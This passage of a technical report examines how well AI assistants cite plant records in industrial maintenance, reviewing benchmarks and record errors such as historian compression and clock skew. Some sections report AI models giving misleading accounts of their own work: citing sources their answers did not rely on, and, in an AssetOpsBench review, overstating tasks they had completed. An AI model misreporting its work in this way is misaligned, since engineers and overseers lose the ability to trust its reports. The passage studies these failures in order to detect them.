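fell from 98.9 to −11.6 or lower. That is a drop of at least 110.5 over 477 hours, or 0.23 per hour. With everything else fixed, each hour since maintenance therefore multiplies the odds of a comp3 failure, relative to health, by at least 1.26. Over one day the odds grow about 260-fold. Real components don't wear like that. More likely, the hours since maintenance separate failed from healthy episodes almost perfectly in the training data, and the regression has turned that pattern into an extreme coefficient.

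Such a pattern need not be causal. If a plant services its lightly loaded machines on time and its heavily loaded ones late, the recently serviced machines could fail less often even if the service had no effect. The substitution also keeps the failing machine's voltage, pressure and vibration readings, which real maintenance might have changed. The training data may contain no freshly serviced machine with such readings.

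The automatic check on what-if answers is even looser. It compares only the direction of the change with the program's result, so an answer in which the risk fell from 1.000 to 0.999 would pass.

### Whether the answer depended on the evidence

A model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever document looks closest. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the model had retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. If faithfulness instead meant only that the statement depends on the source, a model that relied on a reading but misread it would be faithful but wrong.

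Researchers tested Command R+, a model its developer had trained to answer with citations, for post-rationalisation. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, pasted it into another document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, and 57% of the time if it was a relevant one that the first answer hadn't cited.

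Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the results with runs that had no pasted words. In one case the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, though the Ledger article was still available. Pasted words redirected 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and 2.9% on general web text. Three search models trained from the same base with rewards for correct answers did no better, though the study could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points.

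Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that these results could have a more innocent explanation. The altered document does contain the pasted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the documents. The experiments are better evidence that citations depend on a document's wording than that answers come from memory.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the documents, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the documents, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original number has not taken it from the documents. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

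The rates depend heavily on the method. When Abbas and colleagues first ran the test, they forgot to change the numbers in document titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The size of the change also matters. One model's rate was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The smaller change gives the fairer estimate, because rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable.

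NLI checks failed to detect the claims from memory. On average, they gave these claims lower support scores than claims from the documents in only 51% of comparisons, which is about chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers, but in this experiment the documents no longer agreed. For one model, none of the 35 claims from memory had its number in a cited passage, yet the NLI model gave them a higher average score than the other claims, 0.33 against 0.21. Comparing the numbers would have caught all 35. Software that checks plant data should therefore compare values directly, because an entailment check can miss a wrong reading.

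Citing and answering may be partly separate processes inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Amplifying the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. If plant assistants work similarly, one that is asked about the bearings on P-204 might cite a manual page because it names P-204, regardless of what the page says about bearings.

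Memory is less of a concern for readings than for diagnoses, because a model cannot have learned this morning's vibration reading for P-204 in training. Abbas and colleagues found a similar difference in one model, where 13.2% of the claims it could produce without documents came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the rest. All these experiments used general-knowledge questions, and most used small models, so the rates for plant assistants are unknown.

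### Whether support is enough

For single values, faithfulness doesn't matter once someone has confirmed that the evidence supports the claim. If the historian shows that vibration rose from 2.5 to 3.5 mm/s, then it rose, wherever the model got the numbers. Faithfulness is also hard to check answer by answer. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of identifying claims a model made from memory, and their own detector, one of the two best, was still too inaccurate to use. On their main set of questions, more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms at every setting.

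The objection is weaker for a diagnosis, because an answer can leave out evidence against it. Suppose the assistant also retrieved a steady bearing temperature for P-204 and a log showing that operators had raised the pump's speed in steps over the same three days. The higher speed could explain the extra vibration. If the answer cites only the vibration readings, a check limited to those records would find nothing wrong, because the readings exist, match the answer, and give some support to the diagnosis.

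Widening the check to everything the assistant retrieved helps only if the check looks for disagreement. Common measures of factual accuracy count a claim as supported if any one document supports it, as Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore*. Their alternative labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim, and computes

conflict ratio = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

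If a checker decides that the temperature and speed records both contradict the bearing diagnosis, the ratio is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The ratio counts all documents equally, although one speed log might outweigh ten work orders. Liu and colleagues gave three models 100 contentious questions with conflicting web sources. About half of the claims in the models' answers had evidence on both sides, and prompting the models for balance changed this little. Liu and colleagues chose these questions for their conflicts, so that share is not typical of ordinary questions.

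Omitted evidence is therefore a good reason to check beyond the cited records, but not by itself a reason to test faithfulness. The diagnosis might depend on the vibration readings exactly as cited and still fail to account for the speed change. To catch the omission, an auditor has to compare the claim with the other records the assistant retrieved, and ideally with those it should have retrieved.

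Faithfulness matters when an uncited record has shaped the answer. Suppose the assistant also read a shift note saying that production needs P-204 until Friday, then advised that the pump can run until Friday and cited the vibration readings. An auditor could remove the note, ask again and see whether the date changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) runs this kind of test by removing each source in turn and measuring changes in the answer's wording and citations. In its worked example, the answer was correct and its citations passed an audit, but seven uncited sources affected the output. The number means little, because the threshold counts about half of the sources as influential by design, and a source can count even if removing it only changes the phrasing. The method is still useful for finding influences that the citations don't show.

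Faithfulness also affects whether a plant should trust the next answer. An assistant that diagnoses a bearing fault whenever a pump vibrates will sometimes be right, and the evidence will support those answers. The plant can test for this before relying on the assistant by changing the readings in a copy of its data and asking again. If the diagnosis stays the same when the vibration falls instead of rising, it did not depend on the trend it cited. The altered readings should be plausible, because an assistant that correctly rejects an impossible value will appear to ignore the data.

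## Tests of systems that must cite plant records

Several research groups have built assistants that work from plant records and have published their scores. IndustryAssetEQA, the system behind the episode facts and automatic checks described above, makes the model cite its evidence in every answer. Condition Insight, built mainly by IBM researchers, has run inside commercial maintenance software. AssetOpsBench tests the more basic skill of finding the right records.

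### From a question to a checked answer

In IndustryAssetEQA, the language model does a fairly small part of the work. Before anyone asks a question, a program called the fact extractor computes the episode facts described earlier, which also include the machine's age and model. An episode store keeps them in a small database. One table holds each complete fact, and another gives every feature its own row so software can search for, for example, all episodes with a peak vibration above 60.

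The FMEA knowledge is a graph of 210 items, such as sensors and failure modes, joined by 1,004 labelled links, such as "indicated by" and "mitigated by". Shyalika and colleagues used a text classifier to compare the links with written specifications and judged 96% of them valid. However, they also report that support ranged from about 77% for descriptions to under 10% for links to examples, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

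The system first classifies each question as descriptive, temporal, diagnostic, what-if or action. It fetches the relevant episode and FMEA entries, and runs the risk model if the question calls for it. A prompt builder puts this material into a block of evidence and instructs the language model to use nothing else. The language model must reply in JSON, a format that software can read field by field, with a direct answer, its reasoning, its provenance and a confidence value. For what-if and action questions, it must also give the risk before and after the change, and a direction of change that agrees with those numbers.

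A verifier then checks that the reply has the required fields and that its citations pass the existence check described earlier. The verifier is ordinary code, so the same reply always gets the same verdict. A safety gate logs and flags replies that fail and sends them to a person.

### Scores for citing and explaining

Shyalika and colleagues tested the system on 13,241 episodes from four existing datasets. The episodes came from a Microsoft dataset covering 100 machines (5,716), NASA simulations of jet engines (4,842), a laboratory hydraulic rig (2,205), and a demonstration line that sorts wood from metal (478). They yielded about 43,000 questions. As the paper describes the datasets, only Microsoft's includes maintenance records and none has free-text work orders, so the tests are mostly about citing telemetry.

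Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, answered the questions in five set-ups, each of which adds something to the one before. In each cell below, the score for GPT-4o-mini comes first:

| Set-up | Valid format | Valid citation | Correct label | What-if direction | Entailment | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and a short summary | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
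| + episode data | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| + FMEA graph | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| + required format, citations and verifier | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| + risk model (full system) | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.74 |

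In the full system, 89% of answers had valid citations with either model. In use, the safety gate would send the other 11% to a person, so the errors most likely to reach an engineer are those the verifier doesn't check for. For example, an answer's citations could all exist while its explanation is partly unsupported. With GPT-4o-mini, 28% of explanation sentences fell below the entailment threshold, and software could not validate a third of the extracted claims.

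The label score is less impressive than it looks. In the paper's sample prompt, the episode's identifier contains the label and the evidence block names the failure. If the other prompts follow this pattern, a model can score well by repeating text from the prompt.

The what-if score has a similar weakness. It doubles when the language model receives the risk model's output, but the risk model also supplies the answer key, so the score of 0.88 shows how often the language model repeated the direction it was given. Experts reviewed a sample of the directions for plausibility, but nobody compared them with what happened to real machines after maintenance. The paper describes the earlier scores of about 0.45 as near chance, but random guessing among the three possible answers (up, down or no change) would score about 0.33. Always answering "down" might score much higher, since servicing a part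 should usually lower its risk.

The FMEA graph improved explanation quality the most, raising GPT-4o-mini's entailment score from 0.23 to 0.56. Part of that gain may not reflect better explanations, because the extra FMEA text in the prompt gives the entailment check more sentences to match.

### What enforcing provenance adds

The paper's main evidence for provenance comes from ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of the full system at a time. They used GPT-4o-mini for these:

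| Part removed | Entailment | Full pass | What-if direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Risk model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Provenance enforcement | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| FMEA graph | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Episode store | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The "full pass" score, which combines the scores for format, citation and label, falls from 0.89 to 0.19 without provenance enforcement, the largest drop in the table. However, that ablation also removes the instruction to reply in JSON. Without that instruction, a model will often fail a check for JSON fields, however good its evidence. A fairer test would have kept the format and removed only the verifier and the citation requirement.

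The paper also defines full pass in two ways. Below the table, it is the average of the three scores, which for the full system would be (0.88 + 0.89 + 0.94) ÷ 3 = 0.90. In the appendix, it is the share of answers that pass every check, which can't exceed the lowest score, 0.88. The printed 0.89 fits neither definition. The 0.19 is unlikely to be an average, because a similar set-up in the main table, with episode data and the FMEA graph but free-text replies, averages 0.62. If the paper averaged the scores for one figure and counted answers that pass every check for the other, the two figures aren't comparable. Using averages for both, the drop would be from 0.90 to roughly 0.62.

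Entailment is a better measure here because it doesn't depend on the reply's format. It fell from 0.72 to 0.42 in the ablation. In the main table, though, adding enforcement raised it by only 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.03 for Claude. Enforcing provenance probably improves explanations, but these results don't show whether the effect is large or small.

### What the experts found

Ten experts reviewed 22 question-answer pairs without being told which system had produced them. They found severe overclaims in 28% of the answers from the model alone and in 2% of those from the full system. They also rated how well the answers used the data on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the model alone an average of 3.0 and the full system 4.5. The experts agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

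This is the most persuasive result in the paper because it doesn't rely on the system's own checks. But the sample is small, at 22 pairs. Even if experts found no severe overclaims in 22 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The experts may also have guessed which answers came from the full system, since that system quotes sensor values and risk figures.

The comparison also can't show which part of the system caused the improvement. The model on its own had only a short summary of each episode, so the improvement could have come from the episode data or the FMEA graph as easily as from the citations.

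All of these tests were offline. Shyalika and colleagues were preparing a pilot to measure, among other things, how often operators agree with the system and how often it makes unsupported claims.

### Writing from an evidence packet

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Condition Insight was used as an early-access feature in a computerized maintenance management system (CMMS) and evaluated on about 1,500 assets in 16 classes at 14 sites.

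For each asset, fixed code builds an evidence packet with the asset's details, a summary of its work orders, its alerts, descriptions of its meter readings, and relevant FMEA entries. To find those entries, the code turns work-order descriptions and failure mechanisms into vectors and computes the best overall match between the two sets.

The meters are infrequent readings, and the code treats them differently by type. For a gauge, such as one for pressure, it measures how far each reading v is from the average v̄ in units of the standard deviation s:

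z = (v − v̄) ÷ s

It flags readings whose z-score is beyond a set threshold. For a running total, such as operating hours, it checks the increase since the previous reading. A drop in the total means that someone reset the meter, an unusually large or small increase indicates an abnormal rate, and a series of increases near zero means the machine was idle.

The language model writes its findings and recommendations from this packet alone. It also puts the asset in one of three categories: Normal, Needs Attention or Not Enough Data. A separate program assigns a category by explicit rules, and the system compares the two results.

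O'Donncha and colleagues tested the effect of the packet, and of a detailed prompt that includes the category rules:

| Input and prompt | Unsupported claims | Specific statements | Agreement with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records, general prompt | 21.4% | 20% | 68% |
| Packet, general prompt | 0.3% | 66% | 70% |
| Packet, detailed prompt | 0.8% | 71% | 91% |

These figures are from the conference proceedings. The preprint by O'Donncha and colleagues has the same 0.8% and 91% for the last set-up in its text, but 0.2% and 89% in its table.

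Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether claims were unsupported. It graded each statement from 1 to 3 for factuality, and only a 1 counted as unsupported. A statement that went partly beyond the data got a 2, so if the tested model cited a real work order and then guessed at the cause of the fault, the guess might not count against it.

The 21.4% figure for raw records may also be too high. The paper defines a claim as unsupported if the packet contains no evidence for it. A model working from raw records could correctly report a reading that the packet leaves out, and the judge would mark it as unsupported. The packet probably helps, but some of the fall from 21.4% to 0.3% could come from this definition.

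Agreement with the rules rose to 91% once the prompt contained them. This figure measures how reliably the model applies rules it has been given. The researchers did not compare the categories with inspections, so the figure doesn't show how often the machines were in the condition the model reported.

The Not Enough Data category is sensible, because without it the model would have to guess about assets with few records. O'Donncha and colleagues report that a substantial portion of assets fell into it but give no percentage, so readers can't tell how much of the low error rate comes from declining to assess the hard cases. They also don't report how many of those assets an engineer could have assessed from the same records.

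### When the packet itself is wrong

A low rate of unsupported claims is reassuring only if the packet is right. Suppose pump P-204 raised a high-temperature alarm and the import program lost it. The packet would show no alerts, so the model would write that no alarm had occurred, and the judge would rate that statement fully supported. If the category rules drew on the same data, they could return Normal, and the model's answer would match. Both measures would then be perfect even though the engineer was not told about the alarm.

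The code that summarises the records can also miss problems. P-204's six vibration readings have a mean of 3.0 mm/s and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the last reading, 3.5, has a z-score of 1.2. A threshold of 2 or 3 would not flag it. In a series of n readings, a z-score cannot exceed (n − 1) ÷ √n, which is 2.04 for six readings, so a threshold of 3 could never flag anything in a series this short. Condition Insight also looks for trends and sustained changes, which might catch the rise, but a packet could still describe a worsening bearing as normal. The code could also match a work order to the wrong failure mechanism, and the model would then receive that match as evidence.

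To measure such errors, testers would have to compare a sample of packets with the original records. An auditor also needs the packet to see what information the model had, and the original records to check whether that information was accurate.

### Finding the right records

Unlike the systems above, in which code chooses the evidence, AssetOpsBench requires assistants to find it themselves. Each of its 141 questions has a description of a correct response, which may specify the asset, sensor and time range. A language model scores whether the assistant completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result.

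Patel and colleagues tested seven models. The best, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks and scored 77% for data retrieval. Its completion rate fell to 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance instead of choosing each one after seeing the previous result. Small models had particular trouble with work orders. Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, completed 15 of 20 questions about sensor data but only 2 of 36 about work orders.

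An automatic review of 881 runs found 122 cases in which the assistant overstated what it had completed, much as models did in the file-review tests described earlier. Some failures were easier to fix, and one model's completion rate rose from 59% to 66% when the researchers let the specialised agents ask for clarification.

These scores are only indirectly relevant to provenance. An assistant can complete a task without citing anything, but if it retrieves data for the wrong chiller, any citation it gives will be to the wrong chiller's records.

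### Letting the database do the lookup

Many of these failures may come from how the records are stored. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, loaded the benchmark's records into a graph of 12,647 items, such as sensors, equipment and events. In their main set-up, the model translates the question into a database query, the database runs it, and the model puts the result into words. The database does the counting and joining, which language models often get wrong. This also helps auditors, because the query records exactly what the assistant looked up and anyone can rerun it.

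This approach passed 82% to 83% of 139 questions from the benchmark with three GPT models, compared with a published baseline of 65%. A version with hand-written code and no language model passed 99%.

The improvement may be much smaller than the difference between these numbers. The pass rates come from a different scoring program than the 65%. On the benchmark's own scale, GPT-4.1 went from 0.65 to 0.71, though the two scores came from different judge models. With the first version of the prompt, the system passed only 55%, below the baseline. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then improved the prompt while testing on the same questions, so the final score may not carry over to new ones. They report only one run, and they make the graph database they tested.

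The score for data retrieval was lower with the graph, at 0.51 against 0.77. The paper attributes this entirely to questions that need forecasting or similar analysis, which a database query can't do. That explanation seems insufficient, because the paper identifies 35 such questions, and even if all of them scored zero, the rest would average only 0.68.

The 99% result is even weaker. The developers wrote the code with these families of questions in mind, and 53 of the 139 answers came from built-in text without any query to the graph. Those answers are not based on plant records, even when they are correct.

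In another of their methods, a language model adds the missing failure modes to the graph when it has no information about a type of equipment. This let the system answer 72 of 88 questions about equipment absent from the original data. Each added item is labelled "LLM-derived". The label is essential because without it, a later answer could cite the item as if it were a plant record, and an auditor would be checking one model's output against another's.

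### New wording, new machines, newer models

Scores on one set of questions may not predict performance on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together fourteen studies that extend AssetOpsBench, many of them student projects. In one, PHMForge, the best set-up solved 80.8% of 99 tasks about predicting equipment failures. Without specialised tools, the figure was 25%. Rewording questions in the vaguer style of plant operators reduced success from 80.6% to 48.6%. Success also varied by machine, from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors.

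A smaller model showed the same fragility on multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, a Qwen model trained for the task answered 88% correctly, but only 43% after the researchers made changes such as shuffling the options and rewriting the questions.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which all entrants used the same Llama model. The organisers scored them on public questions and then on hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. Planning scores were 11.3 points lower on average on the hidden questions. For carrying out plans, the public scores of 13 teams had no detectable relation to their hidden scores (correlation −0.13). Each score was based on only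 11 questions, so a single question could move it by nine points, and some of this instability is probably noise.

In another of the fourteen studies, the system reused stored answers to save time when a new question resembled an old one. A quarter of the matches it accepted were wrong, often because the questions were about different machines. An engineer asking about one pump could get a well-cited answer about another. Checking only that the citations exist would miss this error, so the verifier also needs to compare the cited machine with the one in the question.

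None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher at retrieving data and following a format. In one of the fourteen studies, turning on extended reasoning in a Gemma 4 model cut the rate of fabricated statements from 12% to 5% but left data retrieval unchanged. A stronger model would not fix an alarm missing from the packet or a what-if answer key that comes from the system's own risk model.

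Newer benchmarks are starting to test whether others can check the result. *ADMITBench* (2026) evaluates a proposed action on the integrity of its records, its evidence, the hazards, the authority to act and the predicted physical consequences. It ties each verdict to a fixed version of the safety case (the documented argument that the operation is safe) so that someone else can replay the check.

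## Errors and gaps in the plant's own records

The checks described so far compare an answer with the plant's records. If a record is wrong, an answer can pass every check and still mislead the engineer.

### The level reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) identifies several causes, including the instrument that measured the tower's liquid level.

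The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body, which depends on the liquid's density, so technicians had to calibrate it for the liquid in use. Its setting was for a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.8, but the hot liquid at the bottom of the tower had one of about 0.55. In such liquid the transmitter shows 78% even when it is completely submerged. As the liquid grew hotter and less dense, the reading fell while the level rose:

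| Time | Transmitter reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

Suppose an operator at the refinery had asked an AI assistant at 13:04 whether the tower was too full. The assistant might have given a perfectly cited answer, such as "No. The level is 78% and has fallen from 97% since 09:51 (tag LT-5100, percent of span)." The tag existed and the values matched. An entailment check would probably have passed the answer too, because it can't detect an instrument error. The transmitter did read 78%, but the level it reported was off by 150 feet.

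The answer would also have agreed with what the operator already believed. He expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, and when a second, separate high-level alarm did not sound, he took that as confirmation. Worn parts had probably jammed that alarm. A complete alarm log would have correctly shown that it had not sounded.

The flow readings told a different story. At 10:10, pumps were sending 20,000 barrels a day into the tower, and the control system showed 4,100 leaving. The second figure was false as well, since CSB concludes that probably nothing was leaving. But even with the false figure, a material balance would have exposed the problem:

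accumulation = inflow − outflow = 20,000 − 4,100 = 15,900 barrels a day

That is about 660 barrels an hour. If both readings had stayed the same until 12:40, the tower would have gained about 1,650 barrels, or nearly 70,000 gallons, while its level reading fell. At least one instrument had to be wrong. But the inflow and outflow were on different screens, and the startup procedure did not tell operators to calculate a balance. An assistant that fetched both flows could have quickly calculated the difference.

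At Texas City, the calibration was wrong. A correctly calibrated sensor can also drift, as age or dirt gradually moves its readings away from the true value. Technicians correct drift by recalibrating the sensor against a known reference, so a missed calibration leaves the error in place. If the vibration sensor on pump P-204 drifted upward by a third of a millimetre per second each day, it would produce the whole 72-hour rise with no change in the bearing.

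### Quality codes lost on export

Many plant systems attach a quality code, such as good, uncertain or bad, to each reading. A broken wire might produce a value of zero with the code "bad". If someone exports only the times and values to a spreadsheet, the code disappears and the zero looks like a measurement.

P-204's vibration record has no reading at hour 36. Suppose the historian actually stores 0.0 mm/s for that hour with the code "bad", and an export includes the value without the code. The mean then falls from 3.0 to 2.57 mm/s, the standard deviation rises from 0.41 to 1.19, and the minimum becomes 0. The slope doesn't change, because hour 36 is the midpoint of the window. If an assistant cited only the trend, the engineer couldn't tell from its answer that the data included a bad reading.

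Deleting zeros can remove valid readings. The zeros from Chiller 9 in AssetOpsBench were real because the chiller was off. Without the quality code, the assistant needs another record, such as the motor's running status, to tell a stopped machine from a dead sensor.

### Readings the historian discards

Historians also discard good readings to save space. AVEVA's PI System, a common historian, does this in two stages. In the first, described in AVEVA's *Exception reporting*, the interface that passes readings to the historian ignores any value within a set distance, called the deadband, of the last one it reported. AVEVA's *ExcDev, ExcDevPercent, ExcMax, and ExcMin* gives a typical deadband as 1% of the tag's span (the width of its measuring range) and warns that a wrong span makes the filter wrong too.

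AVEVA's *Compression testing* explains the second stage, swinging-door compression. The historian calculates the range of slopes for lines that start at the last stored reading and pass close enough to the readings since then. As long as each new reading falls within that range, the historian discards the one before it. When a reading falls outside, the historian stores the previous one and starts again from there. Later it fills in the discarded values by drawing straight lines between the stored ones.

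Suppose P-204's discharge pressure sensor measures from 0 to 16 bar, so a 1% deadband should be 0.16 bar. Someone has entered the span as 100, which makes the deadband 1.0 bar. The pressure then rises briefly from 6.0 to 6.8 bar:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pressure (bar) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| From the historian, correct span | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
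| From the historian, wrong span | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With the correct span and the compression setting also at 0.16 bar, the historian discards the readings at seconds 2 and 4 but keeps the peak. With the wrong span, no reading differs from 6.0 bar by more than 1.0 bar, so the spike doesn't trigger the interface to send a value. The interface also sends a value after a set maximum time, ten minutes in AVEVA's example, but this would capture a three-second spike only if the two coincided.

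Suppose a pump's seal has a limit of 6.5 bar and the pressure reached 6.8 bar, but the highest value in the plant's records is 6.0 bar. If an engineer asks whether the pressure exceeded the limit, the assistant will wrongly answer no. It will cite the correct tag, time window and recorded maximum, and no later query can recover the 6.8 bar peak because it was never stored.

Compression could also explain the gap at hour 36 in the vibration data. If the true reading was 3.0 mm/s, it lay on the straight line between 2.9 at hour 24 and 3.1 at hour 48. A compression setting below 0.1 mm/s would discard that reading and keep the other six. However, AVEVA's *CompDev, CompDevPercent, CompMax, and CompMin* recommends a maximum time of eight hours between stored values. With that setting, the historian would keep every reading, because they are twelve hours apart, and the gap would more likely indicate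 a fault. An auditor therefore needs the compression settings to interpret "6 readings of 7 expected".

Compressing plant records can greatly affect later analysis. In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) applied swinging-door compression to three uncompressed flow records from BP plants, each with nearly three hours of readings at ten-second intervals. Compression shifted the means slightly and reduced the variance. At a compression ratio of 4 (four original readings for each one stored), two of the three records failed a test engineers use to find faulty valves, which they had passed uncompressed. The researchers advise against using data with a ratio above 3 for such analyses.

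They then examined a real archive of 21 tags from a chemical company. Only five had a compression ratio of 3 or less, and the highest was about 94. Vendors tolerate higher ratios. Rockwell Automation's *Snapshot and archive counters*, for example, describes ratios above 10 as over-compression. Its ratio is an average for the whole system, which can hide a few badly compressed tags. It also excludes readings that the deadband removed before they reached the historian.

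Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, tested the same method on artificial signals of 1,000 readings. Overly aggressive compression missed 35% of short-lived anomalies, and compression led to an 8% underestimate of the standard deviation. Because the signals were artificial, these figures illustrate the problem but don't give a rate for working plants.

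An auditor who has only exported data can still estimate how much the historian compressed it. On a straight line, the second difference of three successive readings,

v₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − 2vᵢ + v₍ᵢ₋₁₎

is zero. Thornhill and colleagues subtract the number of zeros from the number of readings to estimate how many the historian stored. Ten readings with six zeros imply four stored values and a ratio of 2.5. The method underestimates compression if the export uses a longer interval than the original. In one of their examples, a true ratio of 24 looks like 4 when ten-second data are exported at one-minute intervals.

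Plants still use compression settings such as 1% largely out of habit from when storage was expensive, according to Control Global's *When real time data that isn't real*.

### Clocks that disagree

After the 2003 blackout in North America, investigators had trouble working out what had happened first. The recorded times of some simultaneous events were as much as seven minutes apart, according to ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*. This was because some recording computers had a backlog and some clocks did not follow the national time standard, according to Modern Power Systems.

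A smaller error can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a valve downstream of P-204 closes and the lack of flow triggers an alarm 90 seconds later. The alarm server's clock is right, but the valve controller's clock is four minutes fast:

| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes | 09:00:00 | 09:04:00 |
| Low-flow alarm | 09:01:30 | 09:01:30 |

The recorded gap is the true gap minus the clock error, or 90 − 240 = −150 seconds, so in the records the valve closes two and a half minutes after the alarm. An assistant could cite both records correctly and conclude that the pump lost flow first and an operator then closed the valve in response. The engineer would inspect the pump, although the valve caused the problem.

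If each clock may be wrong by up to e seconds, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times differ by more than 2e. For smaller gaps, the assistant should say that the order is unknown. The assistant needs the value of e to apply this rule, but few exported tables include it.

Existing benchmarks may not show whether an assistant handles this kind of clock error well. The Microsoft maintenance dataset, the largest of the four in the IndustryAssetEQA tests, rounds all times to the hour. The valve movement and the alarm would both appear at 09:00 with or without the clock error, so a benchmark built on this dataset cannot reveal it.

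The usual remedy for clocks that disagree is a common time source. *Time synchronization* (2015), from ETM, a Siemens company that makes control-room software, recommends two satellite clocks and a time server for complex systems. Timestamps will still be wrong if a backlogged computer stamps events when it processes them rather than when they happen, and synchronizing the clocks doesn't correct earlier records.

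Software can also compare each device's clock with the server's before it loads data. AVEVA's formula for this check subtracts the device's time from the server's and raises a warning if the result exceeds a tolerance. As printed, the formula does not take the absolute value, so software that followed it literally would catch a slow clock but miss the fast one in the example, because the difference would be negative.

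### Tags linked to the wrong machine

An assistant answering a question about the equipment tag P-204 relies on a table that links each tag to a machine. In the plants that O'Donncha and colleagues studied, sensor names were inconsistent and the links between telemetry and assets were often partial or ambiguous. The researchers don't give an error rate, and counts of such errors are rare.

Even a low error rate would matter, because a diagnosis can draw on many tags. If 1% of tags were assigned to the wrong machine and an answer used ten tags, the chance of at least one wrong tag would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, assuming the errors are independent.

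Checking that an identifier exists doesn't reveal errors in the plant's own records. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru trace some of the failures in AssetOpsBench to assistants that invented equipment identifiers, which a program can catch by looking them up. But if technicians swapped two cables and the tag P204-VIB-DE now carries readings from pump P-205, the tag still exists and the values quoted from it still match the record, yet every answer about P-204's vibration describes the wrong pump.

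A plant can check whether a sensor tag is assigned to the right machine by looking at its readings when the machine stops. If P-204 stops and its vibration reading stays at 3 mm/s, the tag probably belongs to another machine or the sensor is faulty. The test cannot distinguish between two pumps that always start and stop together.

Labels in alarm databases can be wrong. At Texas City, the high-level alarm for the drum that received the escaping liquid appeared in the critical alarm database as "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level". An assistant that searched the database for the drum's alarms could have missed it, and an engineer reading the answer would have had no reason to suspect that an alarm was missing.

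### Vague, late and missing work orders

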